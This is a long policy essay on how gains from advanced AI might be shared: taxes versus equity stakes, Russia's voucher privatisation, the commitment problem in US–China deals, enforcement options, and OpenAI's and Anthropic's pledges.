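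Altman wants every leading developer to give the same share, which would reduce this danger because no company would gain an advantage over its rivals by giving. But a voluntary scheme can't guarantee that everyone will join. Anthropic was not discussing a government stake in June, and later announced plans for its own fund. A law that set one rate for all companies would leave them with much less to bargain over.

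### Taxing the winner afterwards

A simpler option is to wait and tax whichever company wins. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. OpenAI's April paper proposed new taxes alongside its fund.

If the government can still collect taxes, a tax raises more than a small stake in the winning company. Suppose the company makes a profit of $1 trillion. Corporate income tax at 21% would take $210 billion, and a fund with 5% of the shares would get at most $39.5 billion of what was left. Raising the tax rate by five percentage points would bring in another $50 billion. Congress could also set the rate after seeing how large the windfall was, and tax a winner that nobody had expected.

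Shares are better than a tax on profits when the winner has a lot of value but little taxable profit. A company that reinvested everything could avoid both corporate income tax and payments under the Windfall Clause while its shares became worth trillions. A fund that could sell a few of those shares each year would have money to pay out without waiting for the company to make a profit or declare a dividend. Sanders's ban on sales gives up this advantage. Shares also cover profits booked in low-tax countries, as the Windfall Clause would.

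Shares taken early may also hold up better politically. A tax on the winner has to pass when the winner is at its richest and can spend the most on lobbying, and a later Congress can repeal it. Congress could return the shares too, but it would have to take them from a fund that was sending money to voters.

Neither method works if the winner no longer has to obey the law. A company that could ignore the tax authorities could also ignore its shareholders. Owning shares early would help only if the owner used its votes before the company became that powerful, as Sanders's commission could. A government with 5% of the shares but no votes would rely on the same courts as the tax collector.

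## The division should wait

Under an early agreement, people would divide something they do not yet understand. Nobody knows how much advanced AI will produce, what people will be able to do with it, or what they will want after living with it for ten years. If the division is nearly permanent, later generations will have to live with any mistake. Forethought supports some early deals but treats this risk as the main argument against them.

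### Losing a bet and making a bad one

A country that would have won everything may later wish it had never agreed to share. That regret would not show that the agreement was a mistake, just as a homeowner's regret over unused insurance does not show that buying it was a mistake.

A party has a real objection if it later finds that its reasoning was poor when it signed. In Forethought's example, someone gives up a claim on future resources because they doubt they would value having much more than they have, then later realises how much they could have done with those resources, for themselves or for others. This person failed to think of something they could have thought of at the time, which is different from being unlucky.

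Societies don't let children sign long employment contracts, take on debt or get tattoos, for much the same reason. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) compares humanity today to "an imprudent teenager". An adult who makes a bad bargain can often earn the money back, but if AI does most paid work, people may never be able to.

A change of values is harder to classify. In Forethought's model, a country with logarithmic utility values an even chance of getting 10,000 units of resources or 1 unit as much as a sure 100, so it would gain by trading that gamble for a sure 500. If its citizens decide after long reflection that twice the resources are always twice as good, they will value the gamble at about 5,000 units and conclude that they sold it for a tenth of its worth. They have learned nothing new about the race, and nobody misled them. It is unclear whether they reasoned badly or just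 changed their minds.

### Russia's vouchers

Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. In Forethought's account, which the figures only partly support, most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

From October 1992, Russians of any age could collect a voucher for a 25-ruble fee. Its face value was 10,000 rubles, or about $25 according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. By the end of January 1993, about 146 million people had one, according to Lieberman and Nellis's (1995) World Bank study, *Russia*. They could exchange it for shares in their employer, bid for other companies at auction, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. The designers allowed sales partly so that poor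 people could raise money and partly because they expected a ban to create a black market.

Many people had little idea what they were holding. "I have no idea what this piece of paper means", a scientist at a Moscow geophysics institute told a reporter for The Moscow Times' *For a Family, What Is a Voucher Worth?*. Inflation had also wiped out most families' savings, so cash was tempting. In 1994, shortly before the vouchers expired, pollsters asked 1,201 Russians what they had done with theirs. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* gives the answers:

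| What people did with the voucher | Share |
|---|---|
| Sold it | 30% |
| Put it in an investment fund | 28% |
| Bought shares in their own employer | 10% |
| Bought shares in another company | 8% |
| Gave it away | 12% |
| Nothing | 12% |

So a large minority sold their vouchers. The poll's 28% can be roughly checked against Lieberman and Nellis's estimate that investment funds had collected 45 million vouchers, or 31% of the total, by May 1994. The price of a voucher ranged from 3,600 rubles in the summer of 1993 to 42,000 the following March, so some sellers did much better than others.

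The insiders succeeded mostly because of the rules. Before a company went to auction, its managers and workers could buy shares on special terms. About three-quarters of companies chose an option that let insiders buy 51% at 1.7 times the company's book value in July 1992, a year when inflation exceeded 1,000%. On average, the auctions sold only 21% of a company. Lieberman and Nellis cite a survey of 19 companies in which insiders ended up with about 70% of the shares, outside investors with 14%, and the state with the rest. Managers alone held 17%, though NCEO's *Russian Employee Ownership Recedes Only Slightly* (1995) reports that they rarely held more than 10%. Even if every citizen had understood the vouchers, insiders would still have had the first right to buy a majority of most companies.

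Selling a voucher to buy food may not have been foolish, either, since the seller might have got more for it than someone who invested it in a fund. At auction prices, ZiL, a vehicle maker with more than 100,000 employees, was worth just $16 million, probably because outside shareholders could do little to stop insiders from taking the profits. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 investment funds with shares in about 5,000 companies and found that the funds had little influence over how insiders ran the companies.

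Some sellers did miss out on large gains. The government exchanged almost 60% of the gas company Gazprom for vouchers, and Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, estimates that this stock was worth about $2.5 billion in the mid-1990s. At Gazprom's 2008 valuation of $307 billion, the same stake would have been worth about $180 billion. But part of the increase came from rising commodity prices, which a sensible seller in 1993 could not have counted on. Much of the Gazprom stock went to the company's own managers and employees. Treisman also finds that Soviet-era managers gained more than the "oligarchs" from a separate 1995 scheme in which businessmen lent the government money against shares in state companies.

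The Russian case is therefore better evidence that a hurried division favours whoever is powerful at the time than that ordinary people make bad bargains. The reformers offered managers and workers the best terms because they needed their cooperation. Leading AI companies and their host governments would have a similar advantage in any division agreed this decade.

It is less clear that Russia should have waited. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, called privatisation the country's most successful reform and reported that more than 60% of Russians supported it. A later World Bank review concedes that the reformers had far more time than they thought and that a slower programme might have left insiders with less, but adds that the former Soviet countries that tried to manage without much change of ownership had no great success. A cleaner process might not have satisfied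 the public either. In a later survey cited by Treisman, 18.5% of Russians wanted to leave privatised companies with their current owners, compared with 13.3% in Hungary, where privatisation was much less controversial.

### People who never agreed

Russia's vouchers at least went to every citizen, whereas a deal between two great powers would leave out most of humanity. Forethought's basic case for early deals is that all the parties gain by their own standards while "nobody else is hurt".

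This is true in Forethought's model, because one of the two powers is certain to take everything, so other countries have nothing to lose. It may not be true if the race could end without a winner. Suppose each power has a 40% chance of taking everything, and there is a 20% chance that neither does, in which case each power keeps a tenth of the world's resources and everyone else keeps the other 80%. Without a deal, the rest of the world gets 16% on average and each power gets 42%. If the two powers join forces and divide everything, each gets 50% and the rest of the world gets nothing. Their gain of eight percentage points each comes entirely from other countries.

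Later generations cannot consent to treaties made before they were born, but they can normally amend or leave them. If AI systems enforced a division so well that nobody could ever leave it, later generations would lose that right. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists the division of space resources and the legal rights of digital beings among the matters people might settle permanently after AGI. If two governments divided the resources before anyone had decided whether conscious AI systems should be owners, they might treat those systems as property.

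Doing nothing could also harm all these people if a single winner ignored them. A fair assessment would compare the deal with what would probably happen without it, but the two powers have a strong incentive to exaggerate how bad that would be.

### Reflecting first

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity make itself safe from extinction and then take its time deciding what to do with the universe. He called this the Long Reflection. Supporters have suggested that it last anywhere from centuries to millions of years, according to *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a hostile blog post.

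The essay *For A Deep Reflection* defends a shorter version. It mainly argues that every past society would have made terrible mistakes on a cosmic scale. People who settled other planets a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and today's settlers might take factory farming. Philosophers also disagree so deeply that one theory's best future can be terrible according to another. For example, a billion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1, count as a gain of 1 billion under a theory that adds up everyone's welfare. They count as a loss of 4 billion under a theory that first subtracts a critical level of, say, 5 from each person's welfare.

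The essay predicts that AI will eventually do more reflecting in a few years than people could do in a thousand, so the wait might be short. One reader replied that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. If each step is 95% likely to be right, a chain of 20 steps is right only 36% of the time. This reader wanted people to reflect while expanding into space, without delaying the expansion much.

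Dividing resources decides who will choose how to use them, though it leaves the uses themselves open. So someone who wants to reflect first might object even to an equal split between two governments.

### What waiting rules out

The race would continue while people reflected, and the gains from a deal would shrink on average until one side won and had no reason to make a deal. The reference article *Long reflection* describes a wider version of this problem, in which making humanity safe enough to reflect might require irreversible decisions about global governance and settling space, the same decisions that were supposed to wait.

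Forethought's numbers give a rough idea of how much reflection would need to achieve. Suppose that waiting carries a 10% risk that the two countries never make a deal, and that otherwise they get the same even split as they would today. Suppose also that signing early would permanently stop them from using anything they learned later. With logarithmic utility, waiting is worthwhile only if it teaches them to do about 1.5 times as much good with each unit. If the risk is 50%, it must teach them to do about seven times as much.

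Someone who thinks that the wrong moral theory would waste nearly all the value of the future could easily accept those terms. But if the countries could still change how they used their halves after signing, they would gain little by waiting and would still run the risk. The case for delay is much stronger against deals that fix what people do with the resources than against deals that fix only who gets them.

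### Safeguards and their costs

Forethought suggests several ways to make early deals safer, but each loses some of the deals' benefits. One is to admit only parties who can show that they understand what they are signing. No one could make a great power take such a test, and people already disagree about how strict it should be for euthanasia and organ donation. In Russia's privatization, a strict test would have shut out many ordinary citizens and left more of the shares to insiders.

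Another safeguard is to limit how much anyone can commit, for example to 10% of their future resources. Forethought proposes this for individuals, but countries could do it too. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a race, and the winner has to give the loser 10% of its 10,000 units. The next table compares how much each country would value this promise, no deal, and an even split.

| Terms | Value with logarithmic utility | Value with square-root utility |
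|---|---|---|
| No deal | 100 units | 2,550 units |
| Winner gives up 10% | 3,000 units | 4,000 units |
| Even split | 5,000 units | 5,000 units |

A cap keeps more than half of the benefit in both cases, while a country that has misjudged the deal can lose at most a tenth of its resources. The main drawback may be weaker safety, since a rival that wants a large amount of resources would still have a strong reason to cut corners if it could expect only 10% after losing.

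The parties could also agree to let a future AI system, or some other judge, cancel the deal if they were clearly mistaken when they made it. Courts already cancel contracts made under duress or because of certain mistakes, but not just because someone judged poorly. However, the side that wins the race will always have a motive to call its regret a mistake. If there were a one-in-five chance that the judge would wrongly cancel an even split after the race, a country with logarithmic utility would value the split at about 2,290 units instead of 5,000. The parties could reduce this risk by recording their odds and reasons when they sign. A voluntary clause also wouldn't help the most reckless parties, because they are the least likely to ask for one.

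An expiry date limits how long a bad deal can do damage. Forethought suggests covering only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and then negotiating again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But if one side pulls ahead before the deal expires, the other will lose its protection just when it needs it. Both sides may also race to be in the stronger position when the deal expires.

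Finally, a deal could settle who owns the resources and leave open what the owners may do with them. This suits people who want to reflect first, and it would let later agreements ban weapons or cruelty. However, ownership is worth much less without control, as ZiL's outside shareholders discovered. So a country might refuse to give up anything valuable for a share whose uses others could later restrict.

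The parties could also leave most of the resources undivided. At even odds, two countries with logarithmic utility could take 1,000 units each, set aside the other 8,000 until everyone else could help decide what to do with them, and still be ten times better off than if they raced. They would have to agree at the start on who would look after the 8,000 units until then, which is a decision about global governance.

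## No promise will hold the winner

Forethought's model of a deal between the United States and China assumes that the winner will honour it. Sceptics think this is the assumption most likely to fail. The two countries would sign as equals, but by the time the winner had to share its gains, it would be far stronger than the other country.

### A deal in two stages

Suppose two countries, each equally likely to win the race for advanced AI, agree to split 10,000 units equally. After they sign, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and must choose between handing over 5,000 units and keeping everything. With logarithmic utility, sharing is worth 3.7 to the winner and keeping everything is worth 4, so it keeps everything unless it would be punished. Both countries can work this out before they sign, so neither expects any payment if it loses, and the treaty is worth no more to them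 than racing without one.

A penalty could change the winner's choice, but in this example it would have to take half of everything the winner owned. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reaches a similar result in a formal game about whether the United States could credibly promise not to use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. In the game, an aggressive state keeps this promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance.

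Ordinary penalties are unlikely to be that large. No court can compel a great power, and trade sanctions hurt only a country that still needs the trade. Reputation matters to states mostly because they will have to deal with each other again, and Patell and Guest point out that a state with overwhelming power might have little need to. Its voters might not object to a broken promise to a foreign rival if they gained from it. A winner might still prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. A forum post, *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, argues that, by definition, a winner that other countries could force to keep a treaty would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

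Sincerity does not solve the problem either, because leaders change, and the same leader may want different things after gaining enormous power. A country also cannot prove its good faith with an expensive gesture today, because a country that planned to cheat would have even more to gain from being believed and would pay for the same gesture.

Smaller promises are easier to keep. A winner that owed only 10% of its resources would gain about 0.05 in utility by refusing to pay, so a penalty of just over a tenth of its resources would deter it. That is still far more than sanctions have usually cost a large economy.

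### Why states fight when a bargain would suit both

The same difficulty helps to explain war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states fight instead of settling. One is that they misjudge the odds. The other is the commitment problem, which can arise even when states know each other's strength and motives perfectly.

Suppose countries A and B share something that produces 1 unit of value a year, and each counts next year's value at 90% of this year's. The stream is then worth 10. A war would destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. If each is equally likely to win, fighting is worth 4 to each and a permanent even split is worth 5, so both prefer the split.

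Now suppose both know that A's chance of winning a war will jump to 90% next year. From then on, A could get 7.2 by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves B at most 2.8. Next year's 2.8 is worth 2.52 today, so even if A also gives B all of this year's unit, B gets only 3.52. B can get 4 by attacking now. A would promise B half for ever to prevent the attack, but both know that A would have no reason to keep the promise next year. So B attacks, and they end up with 8 units between them instead of 10.

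Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalizes from cases like this to show that peaceful bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from a deal. In the example, the value of fighting to A rises from 4 to 7.2, which is worth 6.48 today, so the shift is 2.48, which exceeds the surplus of 2. If A's chance of winning rose to 90% in four yearly steps of ten percentage points, the largest shift would be 0.32, and some bargain would suit both countries every year, though B's share would still shrink.

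Fearon gives two historical examples. Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but he argues that such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns thought he would use them to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

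A decisive strategic advantage would be about as large a shift in power as is possible, and it might arrive quickly. An unenforceable sharing agreement would therefore neither protect the loser nor dissuade a country that was falling behind from attacking its rival's data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts war among the three main dangers of a race for superintelligence, along with losing the race and losing control of the technology.

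War is less likely when it would be more destructive. In Powell's model, if a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, very patient countries fight only when one side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half, no jump is large enough. A war between two nuclear powers may well be that destructive. The country that was falling behind would then not go to war, but it would have to accept whatever the winner chose to give it.

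Fearon himself doubts that AI will give anyone this much power. In his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI will not let a country destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in a single strike or build a perfect defence against nuclear attack. The country could not test either plan realistically, and its opponent could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the loser could still punish the winner to some extent. But a nuclear threat is much more believable against an invasion than over an unpaid share of AI profits.

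### Growing in step

Forethought accepts that reputation and sanctions would not hold such a deal together and suggests several things that might. One is for both countries to grow at the same rate, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win by breaking the deal once. Each would retaliate if the other grew too fast or took more than its share.

This turns one large temptation into many small ones, and it works if the countries care enough about the future. Suppose each country gets 5,000 units a year under the deal. A country that cheats gets all 10,000 units for one year. Its rival then retaliates, and from the next year on both are in an even race that each values the same as a sure 100 units a year. With base-10 logarithmic utility, the cheater gains 0.3 once and loses 1.7 in every later year. A country would cheat only if it counted next year's utility at less than 15% of this year's.

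If one breach settles everything, though, the cheat keeps 10,000 units forever and patience no longer helps. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. They cannot rely on punishing each other later, because the victim will be dead.

A real breach would probably be a gamble between these cases. If the countries value each year's utility at 90% of the previous year's, cheating is worthwhile only if it has more than an 83% chance of being decisive. With square-root utility, the threshold is 34%. This larger appetite for resources reduces the value of a deal and also makes it harder to enforce.

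Each side also has to notice a breach in time. American and Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections to count missile launchers. In another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is much harder to inspect because its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both sides' economic and military secrets.

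Counting chips might be more practical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would halt the most dangerous AI development instead of sharing its gains. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the few factories that make them, and monitor how their owners used them. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of calculations, the treaty would also restrict some research. Monitoring a sharing agreement would be harder still, because inspectors would need to compare how capable two advancing AI programmes were, not just check that both had stopped.

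The two sides could also make a decisive breach harder by staying vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles so that neither country could attack without fear of retaliation. Forethought suggests that AI powers might similarly leave each other a way to disable their AI systems. Sceptics can also cite the treaty, because the United States withdrew from it in 2002, a decade after the Soviet collapse had left the United States much stronger than Russia. It gave six months' notice, as the treaty required, and Russia could do little about it.

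Renewing the terms in stages would reduce what a country could gain by breaking the agreement at any one stage. This approach suits a world in which power shifts gradually. Fearon showed in later work that two states bargaining over land need never fight if each small concession changes their chances in a war only slightly. Powell adds that they may fight over something like a mountain pass, which changes those chances all at once. Automating AI research might shift power just as abruptly. The first country to do it could take the resources that later stages were supposed to divide, without waiting for the next round of talks.

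### Machines that punish a breach

People may decide not to retaliate after a breach, because by then retaliation would only cause more damage. A country that expects this is more likely to cheat. Forethought suggests that each side could give the decision to an AI system built to retaliate anyway. This resembles the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, but an AI system could respond to a small breach with a small punishment.

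A country could also install a system that would punish it for breaking its word. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut power to important military data centres if their owner launched a first strike. They compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint by one participant would automatically bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty needed states willing to carry it out.

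Machines might avoid that weakness but would have others. Each country would need proof that its rival's system would punish its owner. The rival could also train a new AI system without the restriction. A false alarm or forged signal could get valuable assets destroyed. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably refuse certain instructions, let alone pass that refusal on to the systems it helps build.

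A simpler option is for each country to leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if it breaks the deal. But countries can deposit only what they already have. In Forethought's example, each country has 10 units when it signs, and the winner ends up with 10,000. If the winner forfeited all 10, it would lose a thousandth of what it has, far too little to make it hand over half.

Patell and Guest suggest that a country keep some of its AI chips abroad as a deposit. The country could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke the agreement. The deposit could grow along with the AI industry. A very powerful country might take the chips back by force, but it would have to reach them before the host destroyed them. Patell and Guest say the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

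They are more hopeful about persuading a rival that is unsure how the race will go, perhaps because it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or expects to catch up within a few years. Such a rival only has to believe that waiting is safer than attacking, and public commitments, legal limits on the use of AI weapons and regular diplomacy might be enough to convince it. These measures are better suited to preventing a war than to collecting half of the winner's gains.

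### A joint enforcer or a joint laboratory

The two countries could build an enforcer together, such as a military force controlled by AI systems that would uphold the treaty against either of them. Forethought notes that a world police force was not feasible in the past, because any force strong enough to do the job would be worth capturing, but thinks that jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to check.

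But an enforcer that could overpower the winner would itself have a decisive strategic advantage. A hidden flaw in its design could give control to one of the countries, or leave nobody in control. The two sides would also have to build it before either was too far ahead to need it, so nobody would have much experience with such systems yet.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China develop advanced AI together so that neither gets it first. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could always let the other catch up. But if each country only promised to share its models, it could keep its best one secret and hand over a worse one. The paper therefore proposes merging one of the best American laboratories with one of the best Chinese ones, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the new laboratory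 more money and computing power than any competitor. Each country would get its own version of the same model. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without enough chips to run it.

The proposal works only if the joint laboratory stays ahead of everyone else, including any secret project run by either of its two owners. Equal computing power also depends on a promise, because whichever country had more chips on its territory could stop giving the other access to them. The proposal's main advantage is that if the partnership failed, both countries would leave with the same models and with researchers who knew the same methods, so neither would start the new race far behind.

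A shared laboratory would be politically difficult. Before a US–China dialogue on AI planned for September, the Center for American Progress (2026), an American think tank, wrote that even talking about the loss of human control might seem "a fool's errand", given how little the two countries trust each other. Running a laboratory together would require much more trust than talking.

### Contract, charter and trust

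Courts can hold a company to its promise only if someone with *standing*, the legal right to sue over the matter, brings a case. Whether anyone has standing depends mostly on the legal form of the promise.

| Form of the promise | Who can usually sue | How the company might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nobody, unless it misled customers or investors | Change its mind |
| Contract with an outside body | That body | Persuade the body to accept less |
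| Charter of a public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Amend the charter |
| Shares already given to a charitable trust | The trustees, or a state attorney general if the trustees misbehave | Issue new shares that dilute the trust's stake |

To enforce a contract, the outside body needs enough money and independence to sue a very rich company. Other people can enforce it only if it was meant to give them that right. A company could help by paying into a legal fund when it signs, and by naming a second body that could sue if the first did nothing.

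Under Delaware law, shareholders of a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI or Anthropic can sue its directors for neglecting the public purpose in its charter only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that would be about $17 billion of stock. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. The public cannot sue on these grounds, even though it is supposed to benefit.

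The directors and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally change a charter, so a sharing promise in one lasts only as long as the owners want to keep it. Drafters could strengthen the promise by giving an outside body a special share with a veto over any change to the clause. That body could also go to court as a shareholder if the company ignored the clause.

Putting shares in an irrevocable trust is the most secure method, because the company hands over something today instead of promising to later. The trustees would not have to make a reluctant company pay a windfall, though they would still depend on it to declare dividends unless they could sell the shares. Transferring existing shares also avoids a problem Forethought raises, which is that courts in most common-law countries generally won't recognise the transfer of income from a contract that does not exist yet.

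Like a tax, all these methods fail against a company powerful enough to ignore the courts. Such a company would be in much the same position as the winning country in the two-stage game.

### When an unreliable deal is worth signing

A deal can be worth making even if it is not certain to hold. Forethought makes this point in passing, and its model can be used to work out how reliable a deal needs to be. That depends on how a breach affects the side that kept its word.

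Suppose two countries are equally likely to win and agree to an even split, but the deal may break down before either has won. With logarithmic utility, the even split is worth 3.7 to each country and racing without a deal is worth 2. If a breach only returned both to an even race, a deal with a 10% chance of holding would be worth 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.17. The deal would be better than racing without one at any chance of holding above zero.

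The honest side may lose ground, though. Perhaps it slowed its own work, shared its secrets or let inspectors into its data centres while its rival cheated. If its chance of winning falls to 30%, the race is then worth only 4 × 0.3, or 1.2, to it. If h is the chance that the deal holds, signing is worthwhile when

3.7h + 1.2(1 − h) > 2

which means that h must be above about 0.32. The next table gives the same threshold for other cases.

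| Honest side's chance of winning after a breach | Deal must hold with probability above (logarithmic utility) | Deal must hold with probability above (square-root utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 19% | 33% |
| 30% | 32% | 49% |
| 20% | 41% | 60% |
| 0% | 54% | 71% |

So the most important factor is how much a signatory gives up before payment is due. With a bare promise to share the winnings, each side gives up almost nothing until somebody wins, since it keeps its researchers, chips and weapons. Even two rivals who distrust each other could reasonably sign it.

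A promise that comes due only after the race has a different cost, because only an honest winner pays. Suppose a country is certain to keep its own word and has an even chance of winning. With logarithmic utility, it gains from signing if there is more than about an 8% chance that a winning rival would pay. This is because giving up half of an enormous fortune lowers its utility only a little, while receiving half when it would otherwise have almost nothing raises its utility a great deal. With square-root utility, the chance has to be above 42%.

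This conflicts with the safety argument for sharing, because a competitor that slows down is worse off if the promise fails. So is a country that gives up the chance to attack its rival's data centres. A deal may therefore be reliable enough to sign but not enough to justify slowing down.

Transferring part of the share early would reduce this conflict. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI leader could similarly give its rival chips, equity or access to its models every year. If the leader later broke the deal, the rival would keep what it had already received and be better able to compete.

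Governments should make the same calculation before accepting a company's pledge in place of a tax. Under the 2020 Windfall Clause schedule, a company with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe $250.8 billion a year. If a government cut the company's tax rate by five percentage points in return, it would lose $120 billion a year, so the public would break even only if the pledge had at least a 48% chance of being kept. If the government gave up nothing, even a pledge that would probably fail would be worth having.

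## What AI companies have pledged and what became of it

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to share what they earn from AI. Neither has made a windfall yet, so neither has had to choose between keeping one and giving it away. But OpenAI has dropped a promise that closely resembled a Windfall Clause, six years after making it and before paying anything under it. Anthropic has moved shares worth about $70 billion into a fund that it still owns.

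### OpenAI's early promises

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In an email that year about starting such a project, Sam Altman suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". The email appears in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which a group of campaigners, including a former OpenAI employee, published in April 2025.

OpenAI's nonprofit filings for 2016 and 2017 set the goal of making AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", according to Fortune (2026). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that by 2024 OpenAI had cut the statement to a single sentence, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Without the word "evenly", the statement no longer limits how unequal the division can be, so a company could meet the goal by giving almost everything to its shareholders and a little to everyone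 else.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and said that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. But humanity can't sue, and OpenAI didn't appoint anyone to sue on humanity's behalf.

OpenAI's second promise is to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

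This promise addresses the most dangerous part of a race, when a company that has fallen behind has the most reason to skip safety tests. It shares no money, but it might still do more for safety than a modest share of the profits would. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and a company that races because it thinks it is the most careful will seldom trust a competitor to finish first.

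### The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a company that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive up to a hundred times what they had put in, and the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the caps. If a first-round investor's $10 million stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor would collect $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

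A hundredfold cap on returns is generous, since an investment has to grow by about 58% a year for ten years to reach it. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which is also when a Windfall Clause would matter.

The cap on profits ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps. In return it received 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, up from a direct stake that the press put at about 2% in 2023. It also received a warrant, a right to an undisclosed number of additional shares, which takes effect if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

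It is hard to tell whether this exchange was fair, because OpenAI also kept the details of the caps private. Suppose investors as a group could receive $1 trillion before the nonprofit took the rest. The next table compares what the nonprofit would get under the two arrangements, leaving out the warrant.

| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
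|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.0 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better under the new terms only if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.3 trillion in total. The warrant would narrow the gap when payouts are very large, but the Foundation would need about 90% of the company to match the old terms at $10 trillion.

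A reasonable defence of the exchange is that the nonprofit gave up a chance at a much larger sum for a large and fairly safe one. If the only possible totals are $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the old terms pay the nonprofit more on average when the chance of the larger total is above about 4%. With logarithmic utility, though, the new terms are better unless that chance is above about 67%, because going from $20 billion to $260 billion adds more utility than going from $2.6 trillion to $9 trillion. This defence is weaker if the money is meant for people who lose their livelihoods to AI, since they would probably need it most in the $10 trillion case.

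Altman gave a different reason, telling employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong companies. If he was right, the cap would have cost investors very little, because it would have limited their returns only if OpenAI dominated. Investors who wanted it removed presumably thought OpenAI was likely enough to dominate that removing the cap was worth something to them.

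The main flaw in the old promise was that no outsider had a right to the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a separate body to have that right by contract, so that the company could not change the terms alone. OpenAI's nonprofit had such a right, but it also controlled the company, and after the restructuring all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. When the company wanted to replace the cap, largely the same people were on both sides of the agreement.

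### What the attorneys general obtained

The only outsiders with clear authority to object were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. They supervise charities, so they could challenge a charity that gave up its assets for less than they were worth. OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state reviewed the proposal for more than a year before saying it had no objection to the final version.

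By then the two offices had obtained 20 concessions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety and security questions the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights. California's terms are in a signed memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), who acted "on behalf of the People of the State of California", so the state can enforce them.

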